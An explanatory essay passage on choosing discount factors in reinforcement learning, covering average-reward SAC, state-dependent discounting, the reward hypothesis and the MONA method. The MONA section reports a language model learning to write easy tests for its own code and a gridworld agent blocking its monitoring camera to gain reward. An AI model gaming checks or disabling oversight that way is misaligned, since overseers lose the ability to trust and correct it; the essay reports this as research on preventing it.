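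Other researchers have built deep-learning algorithms that maximise average reward directly. *Average-Reward Soft Actor-Critic* (Adamczyk, Makarenko and colleagues, 2025) adapts SAC, which normally discounts rewards and adds a bonus for choosing actions more randomly. The adapted version, ASAC, keeps the bonus but removes the discount factor γ. Like R-learning, it subtracts an estimate of the average reward from the reward at each step.

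Removing γ created two practical problems. First, the average-reward equations determine the values only up to a constant, so adding 5 to every value gives another valid solution. To stop the network's values from drifting, ASAC subtracts the value at one fixed reference point.

The other problem is how to treat a fall. Earlier average-reward algorithms used a fixed penalty of 100, which may be far too large or too small for a given robot. ASAC sets the penalty at about ten times the robot's recent average reward per step. Adamczyk and colleagues consider the right penalty an open question, so their method requires choosing a penalty instead of a discount factor.

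In tests on six simulated robots, with 20 runs each, ASAC learned faster and reached better final performance than three earlier average-reward algorithms, which failed to learn useful behaviour on some of the harder robots. Because all four algorithms maximise average reward, this comparison provides little evidence about whether average reward works better than discounting. The supplementary material reports that ASAC also did better than ordinary discounted SAC on the robots tested.

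The most relevant result for choosing γ comes from Swimmer, a simulated robot that moves like a snake. Discounted SAC performs poorly on it at the usual γ of 0.99. Adamczyk and colleagues found that SAC can solve the task with a carefully tuned γ but is sensitive to the exact value, whereas the average-reward algorithms performed well without a discount factor. As with the searches on larger crawlers, the experiment doesn't show whether the lower discount factors made a slower movement optimal or only made the fast one harder to learn.

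Raising γ on every task does not solve the problem. In *An Empirical Study of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Continuing Tasks*, raising it from 0.99 to 0.999 improved the results of three of the four algorithms on a version of Swimmer without resets, where their results had been weak, but made most other results worse. On the humanoid with automatic resets, all four algorithms lost between 42 and 75 per cent of their advantage over random behaviour. Reward centering did not always prevent this harm. The study did not test average-reward algorithms, so it does not show whether they have similar difficulties on these tasks.

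It also found that where an agent starts can affect learning even when it doesn't affect the average reward of a finished policy. In a task where a humanoid has to stand up, an agent without resets got stuck in a small set of poor positions. Occasional random resets moved the agent out of them and, with SAC, roughly tripled its advantage over random behaviour.

### When discounting is part of the goal

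Discounting belongs in the objective when later rewards really are worth less, as with interest or a risk that the task will end. Dewanto and Gallagher also mention people who prefer rewards sooner, and businesses that may fail because regulations or customers' tastes change. In these cases, replacing discounted return with average reward would give the wrong objective.

A single discount factor may still be too simple. Suppose the vacuum cleaner can work in the kitchen, where each step collects 1 gram and carries a 1 per cent chance of breaking it for good, or at the top of the stairs, where each step collects 3 grams and carries a 10 per cent chance. It should stay in the kitchen, where its expected total is 1/0.01 = 100 grams, compared with 3/0.1 = 30 grams by the stairs.

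A single γ can't stand in for both risks. If the designer leaves breakage out of the model and discounts both places equally, the stairs have the higher discounted return at every γ, because 3 is more than 1. If the model includes breakage, average reward is zero for both places, since the machine will eventually break either way. The correct objective uses each action's own chance of survival as its discount factor:

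value = reward + γ(state, action) × expected value of the next state

In *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning* (2019), Silviu Pitis derived the same form, starting instead from seven axioms about rational preferences, including the requirement that an agent's plans stay consistent over time. The resulting discount factor can depend on the state and action, and it can exceed 1 at some steps as long as there is discounting in the long run.

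*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2023) asks when rewards can express a person's goals at all. Four of its conditions are standard in the theory of choice under uncertainty. For example, someone who prefers A to B and B to C must also prefer A to C. The fifth condition concerns time. Suppose that the same step t comes before either of two futures, A and B. Putting t first must shrink or stretch the difference between them by a factor that depends only on t:

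score(t, then A) − score(t, then B) = γ(t) × (score(A) − score(B))

If B is a future in which nothing more happens, with a score of 0, this becomes:

score(t, then A) = score(t) + γ(t) × score(A)

The reward is the score of the step alone, and we add the discounted future to it as usual. If γ(t) is always the same number below 1, we get ordinary discounting, and if it is always 1, we get total reward. Some preferences violate the condition. For example, a day's delay might halve how much someone cares about the difference between 1 and 2 euros but barely affect how much they care about the difference between 1,000 and 2,000 euros.

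These results support discounting as a way to describe preferences, but they don't determine the discount factor, which still depends on the person or the task. So they don't justify a γ of 0.99 that a designer chose because it made training easier.

### Short-sightedness as a safety measure

A designer may also want an agent to ignore the future because long-term planning could be dangerous. Ordinary reinforcement learning gives an action credit for the rewards that follow it, so an agent can learn a multi-step plan that earns a high reward in a way nobody intended. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) proposed *MONA* (myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval) to prevent this. It gives each action credit only for its immediate reward, as if γ were 0, but that reward includes an overseer's judgement of how useful the action is likely to be later.

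The MONA paper tests the method in three settings, two with language models and one in a gridworld. In one language-model setting, a model first wrote tests for a program, then wrote the program, and received a reward if the program passed. With ordinary training, the model learned to write tests that were easy to pass. In the gridworld, an agent could block the camera that monitored it and then collect more reward than the designer intended. MONA prevented these strategies, even though the overseer could not detect them.

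The agent has to be short-sighted, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose an overseer gives strict tests an approval of 0.5 and easy tests 0.3, and the program will pass the strict tests with probability 0.6 and the easy ones with certainty. If the agent also counts a later reward of 1 for passing, discounted by γ, strict tests are worth 0.5 + 0.6γ and easy tests 0.3 + γ. The agent then prefers strict tests only if γ is below 0.5. With γ at 0, the later reward gives it no incentive to make the tests easier.

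The disadvantage is that the agent can carry out a long plan only if the overseer recognises the value of each step. If the overseer thought a crawling robot needed to reach only two squares rather than three, the robot would learn the slower gait, and more training would not correct it. The designer gives up some performance to get behaviour that the overseer can understand in advance.

### What to specify besides the rewards

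The best behaviour for a given set of rewards can depend on how the designer values time, how long the task lasts and where it starts. Time preference is how much less a reward is worth just because it comes later. If it comes from an interest rate, that rate and the length of a step determine the discount factor γ. For a robot that makes one decision a day, a rate of 5 per cent a year gives a γ of about 0.99987 and an effective horizon of about 7,500 days.

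The best policy can depend on how long the machine will run, even when the designer values early and late rewards equally. Suppose one policy earns 2 per step but has a one-in-a-thousand chance of permanently breaking the machine at each step, while another earns 1 per step with no such risk. The safe policy has the higher long-run average reward, because the risky one eventually earns nothing. But over 1,000 steps, the risky policy has an expected total of about 1,265, compared with 1,000 for the safe one. The safe policy moves ahead only after about 1,600 steps. A designer who plans to use the machine for a limited time should therefore state how long, instead of choosing between average reward and a convenient γ.

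Where the agent starts matters if the task is short, if the designer discounts rewards, or if the agent can't get from every part of the task to every other. Naik's example has two separate loops, one that gives a reward of +1 per step and one that gives −1. The expected average reward is 0.8 if the agent has a 90% chance of starting in the +1 loop, and −0.8 if that chance is 10%.
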